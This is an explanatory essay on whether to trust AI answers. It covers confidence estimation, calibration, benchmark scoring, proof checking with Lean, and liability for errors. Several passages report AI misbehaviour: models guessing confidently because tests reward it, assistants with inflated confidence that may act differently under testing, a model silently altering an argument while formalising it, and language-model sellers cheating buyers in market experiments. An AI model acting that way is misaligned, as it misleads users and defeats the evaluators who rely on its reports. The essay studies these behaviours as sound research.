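The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one, which any user can do. Researchers can also look at the probability the model gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of A, B, C and D serve as its confidence in each option. For a short answer, researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true". Users can't see these figures, and companies often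 restrict outside researchers' access to them.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret for a full sentence. A model may be torn between "a few days should be fine" and "short-term use is usually safe", although the two give the same advice. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that allows for this. It has the model answer the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. The spread of the answers over these groups is their semantic entropy:

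entropy = −(the sum of p × ln p over all the groups)

Here p is the share of answers in a group. Ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0, however differently they are worded. If seven say ibuprofen is safe and three say it isn't, the entropy is 0.61, and an even split gives 0.69. High entropy is a sign that an answer may be wrong, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, the entropy will still be low.

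It isn't clear which of these methods works best. Ding compared three of them on 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement among repeated answers had a 0.31 correlation with correctness, stated confidence 0.21, and the true-or-false method 0.19. With so few questions, those differences could easily be due to chance.

None of these signals separates right answers from wrong ones very well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published AUROC scores for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, where a perfect signal would score 1. In the paper's example, a model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

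### Calibrated overall and wrong in every domain

Suppose an assistant states 80% confidence in every answer. It is right 95% of the time in half its domains, including tax, and 65% of the time in the rest, including drug combinations. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but the 80% figure is wrong in every domain. Someone with a tax question would waste time checking an answer that is almost certainly right. Someone asking about drug combinations would expect one answer in five to be wrong, when more than one in three are.

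Multicalibration, introduced by Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018, is a stricter standard. It starts from a list of groups of questions, which may overlap. A system is multicalibrated if, within every group on the list, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other confidence level. An algorithm achieves this by looking for a group and a level where the stated confidence is too far off, correcting those figures, and repeating until it finds no more. The assistant above would then state 95% confidence on tax and 65% on drug combinations.

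The corrections require answers that somebody has marked as right or wrong. Measuring accuracy to within five points for one group at the 80% stated confidence level takes about 250 marked answers. With ten levels and 1,000 domains, the total is about 2.5 million. Overlapping groups can share some of this data, but if only one question in 1,000 is about one class of drugs, a random sample will contain very few of them. The method also can't correct a group nobody thought to list.

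A correction fitted in one domain can make confidence estimates worse in another, though reusing it would take much less work than fitting one for each domain. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a system that chooses from a fixed set of options. A correction fitted on one batch of synthetic questions reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.188 to 0.033 on another batch of the same kind. When the researchers applied such a correction to a public dataset, a measure of how badly the probabilities fitted the right answers rose from 0.123 to 0.232.

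### Why models guess

An unsure model could decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models often guess instead because developers' tests reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins with a model's early training, in which it learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model at this stage should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance. But when DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

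"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' confident guessing to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting uncertainty earns nothing. Of ten influential benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

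They propose stating a threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points, so it should answer. If it is 60% sure, it can expect to lose 0.6 points and should decline. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

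A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests the idea on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and declined if its answers conflicted. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a company that cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. With a 1-point penalty for errors, the same change raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

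The researchers then told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the threshold. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero when they answered only once, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Smaller models may hardly respond to the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be right, the threshold barely affected their decisions. A model that often declines may therefore be reacting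 to the wording of its instructions rather than to its chance of being right.

### How current models do

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test that does penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, which models must answer from memory. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so it corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis now lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of its answers right and a score of 67, which implies that about 12% were wrong. Comparing this with Artificial Analysis's earlier figures for Claude Fable 5.1 gives roughly:

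| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The newer model gave half as many wrong answers but seems to have declined no more often. When it didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining. At a threshold of 0.9, which might suit medical questions better, the same answers would score 0.79 − 9 × 0.12, or about −0.29. A model that had been told about the harsher penalty would presumably decline more often, and an assistant that can search the web should answer more questions correctly.

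The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. In the earlier figures, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

A similar confusion can affect guarantees about errors. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), some methods limit the chance of a wrong answer across all questions, which differs from the error rate among the answers a model gives. If a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, that is 5% of the questions but 12.5% of its answers. A user who reads one of those answers needs the second figure.

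The ranking of models also depends on the domain. In Artificial Analysis (2025), no model led in all six domains. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in domains including law and software engineering. The GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more accurate overall but lost points by guessing. Those models are now old, so the ranking has probably changed.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, measured stated confidence directly. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and asked for a probability with every answer. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103, but five of the models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newest.

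Calibration varied with the type of question. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact words of well-known books. On questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, the better models gave 25% confidence but were right far more often. These were deliberately odd questions, with 50 of each type, so they don't show how well calibrated the models would be on questions about drugs.

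### What people make of it

A model's internal confidence seems to be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the judgment users form by reading the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

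Participants tended to think the models were more accurate than they were. Longer explanations made this worse in a second experiment, where people trusted them more than short ones but were no better at spotting errors. Trust fell when an explanation began with "I am not sure". Among only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates of accuracy were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

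The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions still didn't improve, because they knew which answers to doubt but didn't know enough to correct them. Someone who can check a doubtful answer with a pharmacist should benefit more. The models in the study are old, but today's assistants also write fluent explanations for wrong answers.

People react much less to a label placed beneath an answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong and came with a sign of high or low confidence, a list of sources, both or neither. The confidence sign was a figure (85% or 30%), a label or cautious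 wording.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence sign at 3.77 on average, and of those with a low-confidence sign at 3.62. That is a tiny gap for signs meant to be as far apart as 85% and 30%. The type of indicator also had a small effect on trust, which vanished once participants learned whether the answer was right. This doesn't show that such signs are useless beforehand, since people no longer need them once they know the result. The small effect beforehand is more discouraging, but participants saw only one answer each and had no chance to learn whether the signs were reliable.

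Part of the problem may be that people disagree about what a confidence rating means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the same interview. In a separate survey of 1,000 American users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, but asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

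Even a reader who understands the number has to decide how high it must be before she relies on the answer. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One respondent trusted ChatGPT's information completely when it was "ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. The confidence a reader should require depends on what she plans to do with the answer, even though her plans don't change the chance that it is right. Kalai and colleagues' rule works for readers too. If harming her kidneys would be nine times as bad for the woman as a week's relief from back pain would be good, she should take the ibuprofen only if she is more than 90% sure it is safe.

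### When the seller inflates the number

A company could train or instruct its assistant to claim 95% confidence in every answer at almost no expense, and users might like it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, so a model can become overconfident without anybody intending it. Users can't easily catch the inflation from a single wrong answer, because one in ten answers given at 90% confidence should be wrong.

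Companies' own figures are also hard to check. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The model's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies and 2% in one saved about three hours later, and its predecessor's figure fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers represented its best estimate of the available model's performance. That may well be true, but readers could not tell which figure was right.

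An outside tester could check stated confidence against results over many answers, which a single user can't do. Out of 1,000 answers given with 90% confidence, about 100 should be wrong, and chance would rarely push the number above 120. If the tester finds 150, the company has been overstating its model's confidence. The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes this. An assistant that is right 70% of the time and says so scores 0.21, but if it says 95%, it scores 0.27. A company that played safe by giving its model's average accuracy on every answer would also score worse than a rival whose stated confidence was reliably higher for good answers than for bad ones.

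The tester would have to use questions the company hasn't seen and ask them through ordinary accounts, or the assistant could state lower confidence on the test than it does elsewhere. The tester would also need to know the right answers, which is hard on subjects where experts disagree. Each domain would need its own score, because a company could otherwise offset inflated confidence figures on drugs with overly cautious ones on tax.

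If the woman's assistant states 95% confidence in its answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril, that figure is specific to her answer, but she still needs a track record to trust it. She needs to know that when this version of the assistant states 95% confidence about drug combinations, it is right about 95% of the time.

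## Checking the answer instead of its source

People who can check an answer don't need to know its source's track record, or anything else about the source. Checking helps most when an answer is hard to find but easy to check.

### Finding and checking

The standard example is 3-SAT, a problem that starts with a list of conditions on a set of on-off switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". Each condition involves up to three switches, and the task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. With 100 switches there are 2^100 settings, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Real programs usually do far better, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every list. Checking a proposed setting is easy, because anyone can read down the list and see whether it meets each condition,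 regardless of where the setting came from.

Computer scientists still don't know whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which is the P versus NP question. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if every such problem can be, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

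A solution to a 3-SAT problem shows that the problem is solvable, but there is no known way to give a short proof for every problem that isn't. Safety claims pose a similar difficulty. One well-documented case of kidney failure caused by taking ibuprofen with lisinopril would refute the claim that the combination is never harmful, but no single fact could confirm it.

OpenAI's record in mathematics shows how little reputation matters when experts can check an answer. In October 2025 one of its vice-presidents announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Live in the Future (2026), the model had only found solutions that were already in print, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, about how many pairs of points can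 lie exactly one unit apart. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians, and Bloom signed the paper they wrote supporting it.

### What a proof checker guarantees

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, is the claim that for some fixed number c above zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest lists with n switches. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published a method whose exponent is roughly n × log log n / √(log n). For large enough n, this is smaller than cn for any fixed c above zero, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it, with a core algorithm that an internal Claude model found on October 16 with no human input.

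Outsiders couldn't use either company's model, so they had no track record to go on. They could still check the result without one, because both companies had also produced proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and theorems already proved. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while writing such a proof, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again.

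Careless or dishonest authors can still mislead people who use Lean. They can write "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, or add an axiom that assumes what they were supposed to prove. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones. It explains how to list every axiom a proof depends on. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write out the theorem separately and use a tool to check that the submitted proof proves exactly that theorem. People who do all this still have to trust Lean's logic, its kernel, the tool and whoever wrote out the theorem.

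The biggest risk in checking a proof with Lean is probably that somebody codes the theorem incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different one. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), says this is the issue, rather than bugs in Lean. Suppose a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally required one of its numbers to be both positive and negative. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, because no such number exists, but that wouldn't prove Fermat's actual theorem.

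Reading the statement takes much less work than reading the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof of 13 million lines, which Claude wrote in 11 days. The theorem takes one sentence to state. Someone checking the statement must also check its definitions, which can take real expertise. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider did this for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result. Its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's but still refutes the hypothesis. He also calculated that OpenAI's method tries every setting on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Although the proof is correct, a reader would be wrong to conclude from the news that computers can now solve such problems faster.

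Most people who accept the result haven't run the check. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was "safe to assume" the hypothesis was false. By then two other researchers had posted simpler proofs, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. People like Fortnow are still trusting others, but they don't have to trust OpenAI. Anyone who found that the Lean proof failed could say so, and everyone else could confirm it by running the proof.

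A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the explanation printed beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a GPT-6 model to write in Lean a wrong argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model silently corrected the mistake and produced a valid proof, so Lean verified the theorem even though the original argument was wrong. The researchers found similar mismatches between the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

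### Proofs about software

Checkers can also verify proofs that a program has certain properties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Work of this kind used to take experts years. The libraries are included in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. A proof can cover every possible input, while such tests can cover only a tiny share, since there are about 10^24 possible inputs of just ten bytes.

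Claude turned existing tests into formal statements and then proved that the programs would not crash. While doing so, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, according to the Russian technology news site OpenNET (2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), so nobody will read them all.

The guarantees are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points, which are particular ways into the code, and inputs under 64 megabytes. They also assume that the computer behaves like a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most PCs use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week after Anthropic's report, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented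 what the company Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program on x86.

A program that never crashes can still be useless, as a compression library would be if it returned an empty file every time. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the zlib compression code in Linux follows the published standard, which is a stronger result. But most software has no such standard, so somebody has to write down what it should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing this description has become the bottleneck as proofs have become easier to produce.

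### Checking part of an answer

Nobody can write a Lean proof that ibuprofen is safe for a particular woman. But a long answer contains many separate claims, and she can look some of them up. Suppose it makes 20 claims, two of them false, and she checks five at random. The first false claim escapes her with a probability of 15/20, and if it does, the second escapes with a probability of 14/19. The chance of missing both is

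15/20 × 14/19 = 0.55

so she catches at least one about 45% of the time. To get above 90% she would have to check 14 claims. If she recognises a false claim only 70% of the time when she looks it up, five checks catch one only 32% of the time.

Checking five claims in an answer and finding no errors is weak evidence that the whole answer is correct. Suppose half of an assistant's 20-claim answers contain two false claims and the other half contain none. If a reader checks five claims at random and finds no errors, the chance that the whole answer is correct rises from 50% to only 64%, even if she never misjudges a claim.

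She can do much better by choosing which claims to check. Exact doses, dates and exceptions may be more likely to be wrong than general background, and the assistant's stated confidence may also help her choose. If each false claim has a 60% chance of being among the five she picks, instead of 25%, she will catch at least one about 84% of the time. She should also check the claim about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril, the only one that could hurt her. A random check of five would include it only a quarter of the time.

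### Whether people use checking tools

People check less if they already trust what they are reading, and a chatty assistant may encourage that. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

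Some participants got a highly conversational assistant and others a less conversational one. The researchers also varied what it offered for checking:

- nothing
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that participants had to click before they could continue
- a button that they could click if they wanted to

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The verification icon alone didn't help. Nearly half of the participants who had the option to click a verification button did so, and only they trusted the assistant less. They were also less likely to accept the false claims.

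That is far more than the share of answers for which people even hovered over a citation in Ding and colleagues' earlier experiment. A button is easier to notice than a small citation number, and these participants thought they were testing a product, which may have made them more careful. If the four groups were about the same size, "nearly half" is fewer than 60 people.

Since every answer in the experiment was false, a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked as effective as the button. In *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model* (2023), 1,548 Americans judged political headlines, some with fact-checks from an early version of ChatGPT. PsyPost reports that the fact-checks sometimes lowered trust in true headlines and raised belief in dubious ones. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Decreases Believability*, found that people were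 slightly inclined to judge online news as false, and they warn that teaching people about generative AI could make them doubt genuine news even more. A better test of the button would mix true and false answers and measure whether people got better at telling them apart.

### Using one model to check another

Another model can help by pointing to where an answer goes wrong. Finding a mistake in a long argument may take hours, but confirming one that somebody else has found often takes only a minute. For example, a critic could expose the bad factorisation above by suggesting the reader try x = 0. The original expression gives 1 and the factorised one gives −1. The reader doesn't have to trust the critic, because she can do the arithmetic herself.

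Bastounis and his colleagues used a model this way on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They told GPT-6 Astra Ultra which part of the written proof they suspected and asked it to look for differences from the Lean version. In under four minutes it found a step where the paper assumes control of four extra derivatives and the Lean code assumes five, and it gave the page and line numbers. The model came from the same company as the proof, but they didn't have to trust it because they could look up the two passages themselves. Since they had told it where to look, the example doesn't show that it would have found the mismatch unaided.

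A critic could also make spot checks more efficient. Suppose it flags 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones. In the answer with 20 claims, it would flag about three on average, and these would include at least one of the two false claims 91% of the time, compared with 45% for five random checks. This assumes that it spots each false claim independently, and the figure drops to 70% if both mistakes come from one misconception that the critic either shares or doesn't. A critic that finds nothing wrong is therefore much less useful than one that points to a specific error, especially since models tend to make the same mistakes.

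In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person who knows less than either decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in 2018. They hoped each model would attack the other's weakest claim, leaving the judge only a few points to check. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with questions about stories the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help. The models in that test are now old, and the result may depend on the setting, because the debaters could quote from the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Two models arguing about ibuprofen could quote real studies that the woman has no way to evaluate.

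### Questions that resist checking

People can check a forecast once the outcome is known, as with Goldman's eclipse, but it may still be unclear how good the forecast was. In January 2026, Gasarch expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, to take another 10 to 20 years. It took seven months, which still met his prediction of a proof by 2046, so he calls himself "right literally but wrong really".

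Waiting doesn't help with contested judgements. Someone who asks an assistant whether to accept a divorce settlement can check the value of the house and the law on pensions, but she can't look up whether an extra £20,000 is worth another year of arguing. Two good lawyers could agree on every fact and still give different advice, so a disagreement between two assistants doesn't necessarily mean that either has made a mistake.

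Other advice is a credence good, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Blood tests before and after a week of ibuprofen could reveal kidney damage that the woman can't feel, but a good result wouldn't show that the advice was sound. A trial comparing thousands of people who took ibuprofen with thousands who didn't would show the average risk for those who took it. She would still need someone to judge whether her kidneys are enough like theirs for that average to apply to her.

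## Liability, warranties and insurance

If a roofer promises to repair any leak for free for ten years, homeowners have a reason to trust him even if they know nothing about roofs, because the promise would ruin a roofer whose work leaked. A company could make a similar promise about an assistant's answers. AI companies have mostly promised as little as they can, but courts, lawmakers and insurers are starting to settle who pays when an answer is wrong.

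### What a guarantee reveals

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell answers to drug questions. A's answers are wrong 1% of the time and B's 10%, but customers can't tell which company is better. Each could charge an extra $2 an answer for a guarantee that pays the customer $50 if the answer is wrong. Over 1,000 answers, the guarantee would bring in $2,000. A would pay out $500 for 10 errors and keep $1,500. B would pay out $5,000 for 100 errors and lose $3,000. B therefore won't offer the guarantee, so a customer who sees it can conclude that she is dealing with A.

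In general, a company gains from offering the guarantee only if

error rate × payment per error < extra price

At an extra price of $2, both A and B could afford a payment below $20 per wrong answer, and neither could afford one above $200. A customer who knows neither company's error rate can still use the formula. If a company charges $2 for a $50 guarantee and doesn't plan to lose money on it, it must expect no more than 4% of its answers to be wrong.

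This assumes that customers claim for every error. If they can prove only one error in ten, B's expected cost falls from $5 an answer to 50 cents, and B can profitably offer the same guarantee as A. The payment would have to exceed $200 to make the guarantee unprofitable for B. If customers can never prove an error, the guarantee costs nothing, so even the worst company can offer it. Guarantees are therefore weak evidence about credence goods, much as reputations are.

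Where customers can't be relied on to find errors, an auditor could pick one answer in 100 at random, have pharmacists mark it, and charge the company 100 times the normal payment for each error. On average, the company would then pay as much as if customers had caught every error.

A guarantee could reveal more than the company's average accuracy only if it covered some answers and not others. The assistant described earlier is always right on 800 routine drug questions but right only 60% of the time on 200 harder ones. A $50 guarantee would cost the company nothing on the routine questions and an average of $20 an answer on the hard ones. If the company could tell the two groups apart, it would offer the guarantee only on the routine questions, and whether a customer's answer was guaranteed would tell her something about that answer. In practice a company could separate them only roughly,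 since a model's confidence is an imperfect guide to its errors.

### An experiment with buyers and sellers

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, compared liability with other ways of protecting buyers. In their experiment, 936 undergraduates played 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each round a buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a major problem, and only the seller could find out which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, who paid the seller's price whether or not the treatment worked. Buyers who didn't like the prices could stay out and take 1.6 points.

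The researchers switched four features on or off, which gave 16 conditions:

- Liability meant that the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem.
- Verifiability meant that the buyer could see which treatment she had received, so the seller could charge only for that one.
- Reputation meant that buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, though they didn't learn how other buyers had fared.
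- Competition meant that buyers saw four sellers' prices and chose among them. Without it, the computer paired buyers and sellers at random.

Efficiency in the table is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved between them.

| Safeguards | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Major problems given the cheap treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
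| Liability | 82% | 84% | impossible |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | impossible |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% |

In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability. The expensive treatment costs the seller 4 points more, so a seller who charges 4 points more for it earns the same profit on both treatments and has no reason to cheat. But sellers set prices this way only about 4% of the time. About 95% of their offers made the cheap treatment more profitable, and many buyers accepted them anyway.

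When sellers could build a reputation, more buyers entered the market, but sellers treated them no better. Efficiency rose from 18% to 27%, which was not a statistically significant change. Buyers earned an average of 0.75 points a round, less than half what they would have earned by staying out. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may have made buyers too trusting. They also point out that cheating in their market could go undetected, which makes a good reputation less valuable. A buyer with a minor problem was satisfied with either treatment, so she learned nothing about whether the seller would have cheated her over a major one.

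This was a weak form of reputation, since buyers knew only their own history. But *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a review of later work, found no systematic effect of reputation on fraud. In one study it describes, an undercover customer took a car to garages and said either that she was new in town and looking for a reliable mechanic, or that she was about to leave. Mechanics who could hope for repeat business charged 37% less for the diagnosis, but their repairs were no more honest.

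Buyers paid more with liability, an average of 7.77 points compared with 7.08 without any safeguards, and sellers often charged the higher price for the cheap treatment. Buyers still earned about twice as much with liability, because the treatment always worked.

### Markets with AI sellers

Two later studies put language models into the same kind of market. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) had people play a single round as buyers, facing either human sellers or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Erlei had instructed to maximise the seller's earnings. Without safeguards, 66% of buyers approached a human seller, but only 44% to 50% approached the model, depending on what data it had received about earlier games. They were right to be wary, because the model always gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price, while most human sellers were honest. Under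 liability the difference disappeared, and 77% to 78% of buyers approached either kind of seller.

Buyers also responded to information about the model's goal. In another version, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal, such as maximising their own earnings or the total for both sides. With no safeguards in place, 80% of buyers approached a seller when they could see the goal, compared with 66% when they couldn't, and efficiency was 74% compared with 52%. Erlei measured efficiency differently from Dulleck and colleagues, so the two studies' efficiency percentages aren't comparable. The buyers could also trust the researchers to describe the goal truthfully, whereas somebody would need to vouch for a company's description of its own assistant's goals.

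*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both buyers and sellers. In single-round markets without safeguards, the buyers stayed out of the market unless the researchers had told the sellers to maximise everyone's total earnings. With liability, all of them bought. Over 16 rounds, most buyers entered the market even without liability because sellers cut their prices. However, sellers with no instructions to be fair still cheated almost every time they could.

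Reputation had small and inconsistent effects on the sellers' honesty. When the researchers told sellers to maximise their own earnings, a group of eight earned about $15 a round if buyers couldn't recognise sellers and less than $10 if they could. When sellers had no stated goal, the result reversed, and groups earned $322 over the whole game with reputation and $234 without it. The sellers' instructions mattered far more. Telling sellers to care about fairness, or about the total earned by both sides, nearly stopped them from giving the cheap treatment for a major problem.

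### Sellers who don't know the right answer

All the sellers in these markets could diagnose the problem perfectly, so when they sold the wrong treatment, they did it for money. But an assistant may give a wrong answer by mistake, and neither liability nor the fear of losing a good reputation can prevent errors that the company doesn't know about.

The rule in the experiments was also stronger than any law, because the software made it impossible for sellers to leave a major problem unsolved. Real liability comes afterwards, if at all, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give several reasons why it may work better in theory than in practice. A patient may stay ill after good treatment, so a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad service. She may also know that she is still in pain but be unable to prove it to a court. And a driver whose mechanic must pay for any later breakdown has less reason to look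 after the car.

So the experiments are good evidence about dishonest sellers but much weaker evidence about mistaken ones. The argument about guarantees doesn't depend on cheating, though. Even if B were honest and tried as hard as A, the guarantee would cost B ten times as much.

### What AI companies promise

Companies usually disclaim responsibility for errors. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI advised people not to rely on its output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice, and it capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A disclaimer like this doesn't help people choose between assistants if every company has one, and it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong, because it applies equally to all of them.

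Some companies give guarantees on other matters. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its AI products' output, and to pay any damages, if the customers used the built-in safeguards. A copyright claim ends in a judgment or settlement, so both sides can see what the company owes, whereas a bad answer about a drug may never be discovered.

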